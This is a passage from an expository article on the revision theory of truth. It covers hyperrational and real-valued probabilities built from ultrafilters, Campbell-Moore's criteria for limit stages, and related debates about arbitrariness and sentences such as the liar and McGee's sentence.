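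Revision continues in the same way from any two stages with the same extension. This includes the limit stages, because Herzberger's rule depends only on what happens arbitrarily close to the limit. The stretch between the two stages therefore repeats. After infinitely many repetitions, the extension is again the one at ζ, because every unsettled sentence was outside the extension at the start of each repetition, so the sequence never leaves the loop. Gupta's rule also leads to a loop, but Belnap's need not, because it allows new choices at every limit.

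The Grand Loop condition divides the revision sequence into blocks of length λ, the length of the loop. It requires that, for each block, enough samples include stages from that block and contain the stages in the same positions in every other block they use. For example, if such a sample contains the stages in positions 3 and ω+1 of one block, it also contains the stages in those positions in the other blocks it uses. A sentence whose profile repeats every λ stages then has the same frequency in each of these blocks as in the whole sample. Its hyperrational probability therefore equals its probability conditional on any single block. Since the repetition begins only at ζ, Campbell-Moore and colleagues combine the condition with stability at ζ.

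The Grand Loop condition can also correct the value of the iteration sentence without stability. If we impose it on all blocks, then for any number h, enough samples use at least h blocks and take equally many stages from each. Because λ is infinite, all finite stages are in the first block and make up at most 1/h of each of these samples. The iteration sentence therefore has real-valued probability 1.

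### Combining the conditions

Fineness and stability conflict. For example, fineness requires that enough samples contain stage 0, while stability at stage 1 requires that enough samples omit it. The Grand Loop condition conflicts with stability in the same way, because a sample can't use a block that stability requires us to ignore.

Campbell-Moore and colleagues prove that all the conditions except stability are compatible. By the theorem on common samples, it is enough to find a sample for each finite set of requirements. We start with the stages that fineness requires and extend each into a run long enough for Banachness. We then copy the selected positions into every block that the sample uses or that the Grand Loop condition mentions. The resulting sample is still finite and meets all the requirements in the set.

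A second theorem adds stability for the stages before ζ and restricts fineness and the Grand Loop condition to the stages after ζ. The same construction works with only the later stages. The theorem assumes that ζ is a multiple of λ, but this is harmless because we can take the next multiple instead, and the loop will still be going on there.

Campbell-Moore and colleagues find a simpler combination the most attractive philosophically. Let Z be the stage at which the loop first starts again. They take a fine Banach ultrafilter on the finite sets of stages from ζ up to, but not including, Z. They discard the stages before ζ because each makes some unproblematic truth false, and those from Z on because they only repeat earlier ones. They see no reason to prefer any remaining stage to another, so all of these should count equally.

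The table gives the possible real-valued probabilities for κ = ω₁, Herzberger's rule and an empty initial guess.

| Sentence | Fine | Fine and Banach | Fine and Banach, on one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Q | 0 to 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Iteration sentence | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Iteration sentence and the liar | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Powers of 3 after every limit stage | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

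The last row concerns a variant of the earlier sentence with powers of 3. The original is no longer a problem because it depends on a condition that only finite stages meet, so it is trivially true from ω on and gets probability 1 on the loop. But we can construct a similar sentence whose pattern restarts after every limit stage. Let N be "neither the liar nor its negation is true". Under Herzberger's rule, N is true at limit stages and false at all successor stages. After a limit stage µ, "it is true that" applied n times to N is true at µ+n and at no other stage before the next limit. We can use these iterations to count the stages since the last limit, and so construct a sentence that changes its truth value 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on stages after that limit.

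This sentence has arbitrarily long runs of 1s and of 0s. A sample can consist mostly of either and still satisfy Banachness, so the sentence can have any probability from 0 to 1. Requiring every run to start at a limit stage would narrow this to between 1/4 and 3/4, as for the original sentence under Leitgeb's construction. Banachness also doesn't constrain shifts by ω.

The favoured combination has another limitation. It needs a loop, so it is not available for every sequence that Belnap's rule permits.

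Campbell-Moore and colleagues also consider keeping stability for every stage below κ and giving up fineness and the Grand Loop condition. They worry that the samples could then miss some recurring guesses, and they leave open whether a condition on the ultrafilter could ensure that each one counts. We can ensure this by requiring, for each recurring guess, that enough samples contain a stage where it occurs. For any finitely many recurring guesses, we can find a late occurrence of each and extend it into a long run, so the requirement is compatible with both stability and Banachness. It gives each guess some weight, though not necessarily equal weight.

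### The arbitrary choice of ultrafilter

Even when the conditions determine a sentence's real-valued probability, its hyperrational probability can depend on the ultrafilter. For example, the liar's probability still depends on the choice between odd-sized and even-sized samples. Some fine Banach ultrafilters on the loop give the liar exactly 1/2 and others give it 1/2 + ε/2, so one can still object that the choice of ultrafilter is arbitrary.

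Benci and colleagues respond to the same objection about infinite lotteries. They accept that uncountably many functions describe such a lottery equally well and that, as Kremer had shown, these can differ by much more than an infinitesimal. They propose considering the whole family of functions and relying on what is true of all of them. With every fine Banach ultrafilter, for example, the liar's probability is infinitesimally close to 1/2, but it need not be exactly 1/2. Benci and colleagues also point out that classical probability theory involves an arbitrary choice too, since on an uncountable space one has to decide which sets have probabilities.

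This reply is a bigger problem for the revision theory than for lotteries, because the theory's probabilities have to serve as semantic values. For the last sentence in the table, the family gives only the range from 0 to 1.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2018) objects in *Arbitrariness and infinitesimals* that the choice of infinitesimals is arbitrary even when the number system is not. Some extensions of the real numbers can be defined unambiguously, but one still has to decide which of their infinitesimals to assign to which events. Pruss proved that many different assignments lead to the same decisions. For instance, one can split every probability into its real part and its infinitesimal part and double the infinitesimal part. This changes 1 − ε to 1 − 2ε and leaves 1/2 as it is. The new probabilities are still finitely additive, and a person who maximises expected utility makes the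 same choices with them, provided that the utilities are real numbers.

Pruss's argument is weaker against PrHyp once the ultrafilter is fixed. A single stage then has probability ε because it makes up 1/k of a sample of k stages. If its probability were 2ε, each stage would make up 2/k of the sample, and the shares would add up to 2.

Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals*, call Pruss's alternative functions "parasitic". Their technical objection is that these functions are "external", that is, outside the class of "internal" functions to which the transfer principle applies. That principle carries facts about the ordinary real numbers over to the enlarged system. Their sequel, *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020), argues that internal probabilities on a "hyperfinite" set are not underdetermined.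 Such a set has H members, where H is an infinite whole number in the enlarged system, but it behaves in many ways like a finite set. In a fair lottery with H tickets, each ticket has probability 1/H.

The ultrafilter combines all the samples into one hyperfinite sample with 1/ε members, and PrHyp(φ) is the share of those members at which φ is true. A different ultrafilter gives a different hyperfinite sample, so the uniqueness result applies only after one has chosen an ultrafilter, and that choice seemed arbitrary.

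Bottazzi and Katz (2025) argue in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes* that models without infinitesimals can be arbitrary too. Their example is an ideal spinner that can stop at any angle. They show that, in standard set theory, no selection of the usual requirements determines a unique model of the spinner, with or without infinitesimals. Real-valued probabilities for the revision sequence are also arbitrary, because PrApprox depends on the ultrafilter. Bottazzi and Katz don't consider such arbitrariness a defect, because different models may capture different aspects of a physical process. That defence is harder to apply to revision, because the initial guess and the limit rule fix the truth value of every sentence at every stage. The ultrafilters differ only in how they count those stages, and there is no physical process that they could idealise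 in different ways.

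## What a limit stage should take over from earlier stages

The truth profiles depend on what happens at limit stages. Gupta wanted a limit stage to be "a way of summing up the improvements" made by earlier revisions. The rules of Herzberger, Gupta and Belnap all do this by carrying over the status of each sentence that has settled. In the solo paper, Campbell-Moore argued that limit stages should take over other properties as well. The case is clearest when the revision sequence consists of probabilities instead of truth values.

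### Values that converge without settling

Suppose each stage assigns every sentence a probability, and φ has probability (n − 1)/n at each stage n from 1 on. The values 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, so φ should have probability 1 at stage ω. But they never settle on a single number, so a rule that carries over only settled values would let stage ω give φ any probability, even 0.

Campbell-Moore's remedy is to carry over properties of the whole guess. The property "φ has a probability of at least 0.99" is stable below ω, because it holds from stage 100 on. The corresponding properties for 0.999 and every other lower bound less than 1 are also stable. If stage ω must have all these properties, it must give φ probability 1.

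However, a limit stage cannot take over every stable property. "φ has probability less than 1" is stable too, since it holds at every finite stage. No number is less than 1 and also at least 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so no guess could have all these properties.

The proposal therefore covers only closed properties. A property is closed if guesses that have it can never come arbitrarily close to a guess that lacks it. For example, "φ has probability 1/2" and "the probabilities of φ and ψ add up to 1" are closed, but "φ has a probability of less than 1" and "the probability of φ is a rational number" are not. For truth, closeness means agreement on finite lists of sentences, so a property of extensions of T is closed if a set S has it whenever, for every finite list, some set with the property agrees with S on that list.

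The full criterion requires a limit stage to have every closed property that is stable below it. Campbell-Moore also considers weaker criteria, which use only some of the closed properties but always include the definite verdicts. Belnap's is the weakest of these. The full criterion is the default, and anyone who prefers a weaker one should give a reason.

### Why a suitable limit stage always exists

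Any finite number of stable properties are compatible, because each holds from some stage on, and they all hold from the latest of these stages on. To extend this to infinitely many properties, Campbell-Moore uses the fact that the space of possible guesses is compact. In a compact space, if for every finite selection from a collection of closed properties some guess satisfies all of them, then some guess satisfies the whole collection. The interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, is compact, and by Tychonoff's theorem so is the space of guesses, which assign a number in this interval to each sentence.

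For truth, we can construct a suitable extension of T at a limit stage µ directly. We list all the sentences and ask whether the first is in the extension of T at stages arbitrarily close to µ. If so, we put it in the extension at µ and keep only the stages where it is in. If not, we leave it out and keep only the stages where it is out. We then do the same for each later sentence, using only the remaining stages. On any finite list of sentences, the resulting extension agrees with the extensions at some stages arbitrarily close to µ. If a closed property is stable, the extensions at those late stages have it, so the new extension has it too.

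If the list is fixed, this procedure is a limit rule. It leads to a Grand Loop, by much the same argument as for Herzberger's rule, so the ultrafilters that Campbell-Moore and colleagues favour can be used with it. But Campbell-Moore did not want to single out one rule. The criterion, like Belnap's, tests whether a given sequence counts as a revision sequence, and many sequences pass.

### Consequences for truth

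A set of sentences is maximally consistent if it is consistent and contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. The extension of T is maximally consistent at every successor stage, because it consists of all the sentences that were true one stage earlier. Campbell-Moore proved that, under the full criterion, the extension is also maximally consistent at limit stages.

It is enough to show that maximal consistency is closed. Suppose that for every finite list of sentences, S agrees with some maximally consistent set on that list. Then for each sentence φ, S contains exactly one of φ and its negation, because it agrees on these two sentences with a set that does. If S were inconsistent, finitely many of its members would be jointly inconsistent, but some consistent set contains all of those members. So S is maximally consistent.

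At ω, therefore, exactly one of the liar and its negation is in the extension of T, whereas under Herzberger's rule neither is. The criterion allows either choice, because the liar is in the extension at some stages arbitrarily close to ω and out of it at others. In the procedure above, the result depends on whether the liar or its negation comes first on the list.

The full criterion also preserves relations between sentences, which can be undesirable. Suppose there are two liars, each equivalent to the statement that it is not true, and the initial guess includes both or neither. They then alternate in step. Including both or neither is a closed property, so they stay in step at all later stages, even limit stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aladdin Yaqūb considers it a mere artefact that some of Belnap's revision sequences keep two independent liars in step.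 Belnap's criterion allows us to separate them at ω, while the full criterion never does. One can reply that other initial guesses start them out of step, so the two liars do not stay in step in every revision sequence.

Campbell-Moore concedes that taking over only definite verdicts may be the best-motivated choice for truth, which would leave the usual theory unchanged. This option is not reasonable for probabilities.

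### Sentences about their own probability

The solo paper's main example adds a symbol for probability to the language, so sentences can be about their own probabilities. Under its revision rule, the probability of φ at stage n is Leitgeb's frequency, the share of the first n stages at which φ was true. Let π be a sentence equivalent to "π has a probability of at most 1/2", and let its initial probability be 0.

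| Stage | Probability of π | Is π true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1/2 | yes |
| 3 | 2/3 | no |
| 4 | 2/4 | yes |
| 5 | 3/5 | no |

When the probability of π is above 1/2, π is false and its frequency of truth falls; otherwise π is true and the frequency rises. These steps shrink, so the probability converges to 1/2. In the same way, the probability of a sentence equivalent to "my probability is at most 0.2" converges to 0.2. The probability of π never settles on an exact value, so if the limit stage took over only definite verdicts, the probability of π at ω would be left open. If it also takes over closed properties, that probability must be 1/2.

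The count restarts after a limit stage. For example, the probability of φ at ω+5 is the fraction of the five stages from ω to ω+4 at which φ was true. Since π has probability 1/2 at ω, it is true there, and the values 1, 1/2, 2/3 and so on recur.

Other sentences show why relations between probabilities matter. Let D be equivalent to "D has a probability below 0.4, or it has one from 0.4 to 0.6 and D is true". While D's frequency of truth is below 0.4, D is true and the frequency rises. Between 0.4 and 0.6, D keeps its last truth value, so the frequency goes on rising until it passes 0.6. D then becomes false and stays false until the frequency is below 0.4 again. The frequency never converges, and all we can infer about D alone is that its probability at ω lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The same is true of its negation. If limit stages took over only such intervals, D and its negation could both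 have probability 0.6.

The full criterion rules this out, because the two probabilities add up to 1 at every stage after the first. More generally, finite additivity is a closed property, so the probabilities at limit stages are finitely additive. In the thesis, Campbell-Moore credits this observation to a manuscript on probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano and co-authors.

### Limits of limit stages

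The restart after each limit causes a problem at ω·ω, the first stage after all of ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. If the language also has a truth predicate, the liar's probability converges to 1/2 between each limit stage and the next. But one stage after each limit it is 0 or 1, because only one stage is counted. The claim that the liar's probability is between 0.49 and 0.51 therefore fails at stages arbitrarily close to ω·ω, so it is not stable, and the liar's probability at ω·ω need not be 1/2.

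In the thesis, Campbell-Moore solved this by also carrying over nearly stable properties, an idea Gupta and Belnap had already discussed. A property is nearly stable if, from some stage on, it fails at only finitely many stages after each limit stage. After k stages of a stretch, the liar's frequency is within 1/(2k) of 1/2, so it is between 0.49 and 0.51 from the stretch's fiftieth stage on. Being in any such interval around 1/2 is a nearly stable property of the frequency, so the liar must have probability 1/2 at ω·ω. The existence proof still works, because any finite number of nearly stable properties all hold at once far enough into a late stretch.

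The published paper uses ordinary stability for simplicity. Campbell-Moore leans towards near stability there, but suspects one might also want to ignore some infinite stretches.

### McGee's sentence

Some desirable properties, such as ω-consistency, are not closed. The axiom system RKσ also lacks ω-consistency. The standard example of how ω-consistency fails comes from Vann McGee and uses a sentence M that is equivalent to "for some n ≥ 1, TⁿM is not true", where TⁿM is M preceded by n copies of "it is true that".

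M is true at every successor stage. If it were false at α+1, then TM, T²M, T³M and so on would all be true there. The revision rule would then require M, TM, T²M and so on to be true at α. But M is false wherever TM, T²M and so on are all true, so this is impossible.

It follows that M and each TⁿM have settled in the extension of T before ω. The extension at ω therefore contains every TⁿM and also M, which is equivalent to the statement that not every TⁿM is true. So the extension at ω is ω-inconsistent, although the extension at every finite stage from 1 on is ω-consistent. This argument uses only definite verdicts, so if we also required limit stages to take over ω-consistency, no stage ω would be possible.

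σ-additivity fails for the same sentence, M, in both papers. Under the relative-frequency rule, M and every TⁿM have probability 1 at ω. Each "TⁿM is not true" then has probability 0, but "for some n, TⁿM is not true" has probability 1. In the joint paper's construction, a run of consecutive stages contains at most one limit stage. M therefore has real-valued probability 1 under every Banach ultrafilter, and by Convention T, so does every TⁿM.

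### A sentence that flips at limit stages

The two approaches differ more on a sentence F from Campbell-Moore's thesis. F is equivalent to "either this is a limit stage and F is not true, or this is not a limit stage and F is true". The negation of M can stand in for "this is a limit stage", because M is false at ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on but at no successor stage. (The formula in the solo paper swaps the two cases, which would make the sentence alternate at successor stages, like the liar.)

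If we start from the empty guess, F is false at all finite stages, true from ω up to ω·2, false from ω·2 up to ω·3, and so on. If F's initial probability is 0, the relative-frequency rule gives it probability 0 or 1 at every stage before ω·ω. "F has probability 0 or 1" is a closed property, so F must also have probability 0 or 1 at ω·ω.

Campbell-Moore finds this debatable, since 1/2 seems a reasonable summary of such a pattern. One could use only convex properties. A property is convex if, whenever two probability functions have it, every weighted average of them does too. Finite additivity is convex, but having the value 0 or 1 is not. F can then have any value at ω·ω, because some suitable limit stage gives it 0, another gives it 1, and every weighted average of the two also has all the closed convex properties in question.

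A fine Banach ultrafilter for a sequence of length ω·ω also allows any real value from 0 to 1. Its samples can consist mainly of long runs from the stretches where F is true, or mainly of runs from the stretches where it is not.

Invariance under shifts by ω would force Pr(F) to be 1/2. Such a shift moves each stage to the same position in the next stretch, where F always has the opposite truth value. If the probability of F stayed the same under the shift, then Pr(F) would equal 1 − Pr(F).

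Campbell-Moore and colleagues leave open whether such invariance is possible. Their formula compares the truth value at stage α with the truth value at stage α+ω, which is always a limit stage (5+ω, for example, is ω). No Banach ultrafilter can satisfy this version, because M has probability 1 but is false at every stage α+ω. The formula should use ω+α, which takes stage 5 to ω+5.

With this correction, the answer is yes for sequences of length ω·ω. For each k, consider the sample that contains the first k stages of each of the first k stretches. Shifting it by ω replaces one stretch of k stages with another, so the frequency of any sentence changes by at most k/k² = 1/k. We can choose an ultrafilter that contains, for every n, the set of samples of this form with k > n. This ultrafilter is fine and Banach, and it gives F the real-valued probability 1/2. The condition does not help with longer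 sequences, because ω+α = α for every α ≥ ω·ω.

### How the two methods are related

In the thesis, Campbell-Moore pointed out a defect of the relative-frequency rule, which gives every sentence probability 0 or 1 at the first stage after any limit, however its truth value behaved at the infinitely many earlier stages. Campbell-Moore and colleagues present their own construction as an improvement, and it does improve on the rule in this respect, because its samples can include stages from the whole sequence.

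They also note a technical similarity in a footnote. If the frequency of a sentence is in a closed set of numbers C in enough samples, then its real-valued probability is in C. "In enough samples" thus plays the role of "from some stage on" in the solo paper. F does not have to get 0 or 1 here, because a sample can mix stages where F is true with stages where it is false. The hyperrational probabilities even preserve "less than 1", which the solo paper had to exclude. If the frequency is below 1 in enough samples, so is the hyperrational probability, though perhaps only by an infinitesimal.

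The joint paper's language has no symbol for probability, so it cannot express π. Campbell-Moore and colleagues suggest adding one and interpreting it at each stage β as the probability based on the stages before β. They would use a single ultrafilter throughout and restrict it to those earlier stages, which we can do by removing all other stages from each sample. If the ultrafilter is fine, enough samples contain all of the first n stages. The probability at stage n is then exactly Leitgeb's frequency, and π again has the values 1, 1/2, 2/3 and so on.

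But real-valued probabilities cause a problem after ω. If the ultrafilter is also Banach, π has probability 1/2 at ω and is therefore true there. One more stage among infinitely many makes no difference to a real-valued probability, so π still has probability 1/2, and is still true, at ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Hyperrational probabilities suit such sentences better because each new stage changes them by an infinitesimal, which can be enough to make π false again.

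### Later work

Few people besides the authors have discussed either paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the solo paper's criterion as combining two older ways to amend the revision theory: restricting the admissible guesses and restricting the limit rule. It lists the joint paper among applications of revision sequences, along with Campbell-Moore's 2021 chapter "Indeterminate Truth and Credences", which applies the sequences to degrees of belief.

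The bibliographic database PhilPapers lists three works that cite Campbell-Moore and colleagues: Brickhill and Horsten's article on Popper functions and two entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia. The University of Bristol's website shows two Scopus citations for Campbell-Moore's solo paper and one for Campbell-Moore and colleagues. Cieśliński and colleagues' 2024 article does not develop the semantic probabilities further.
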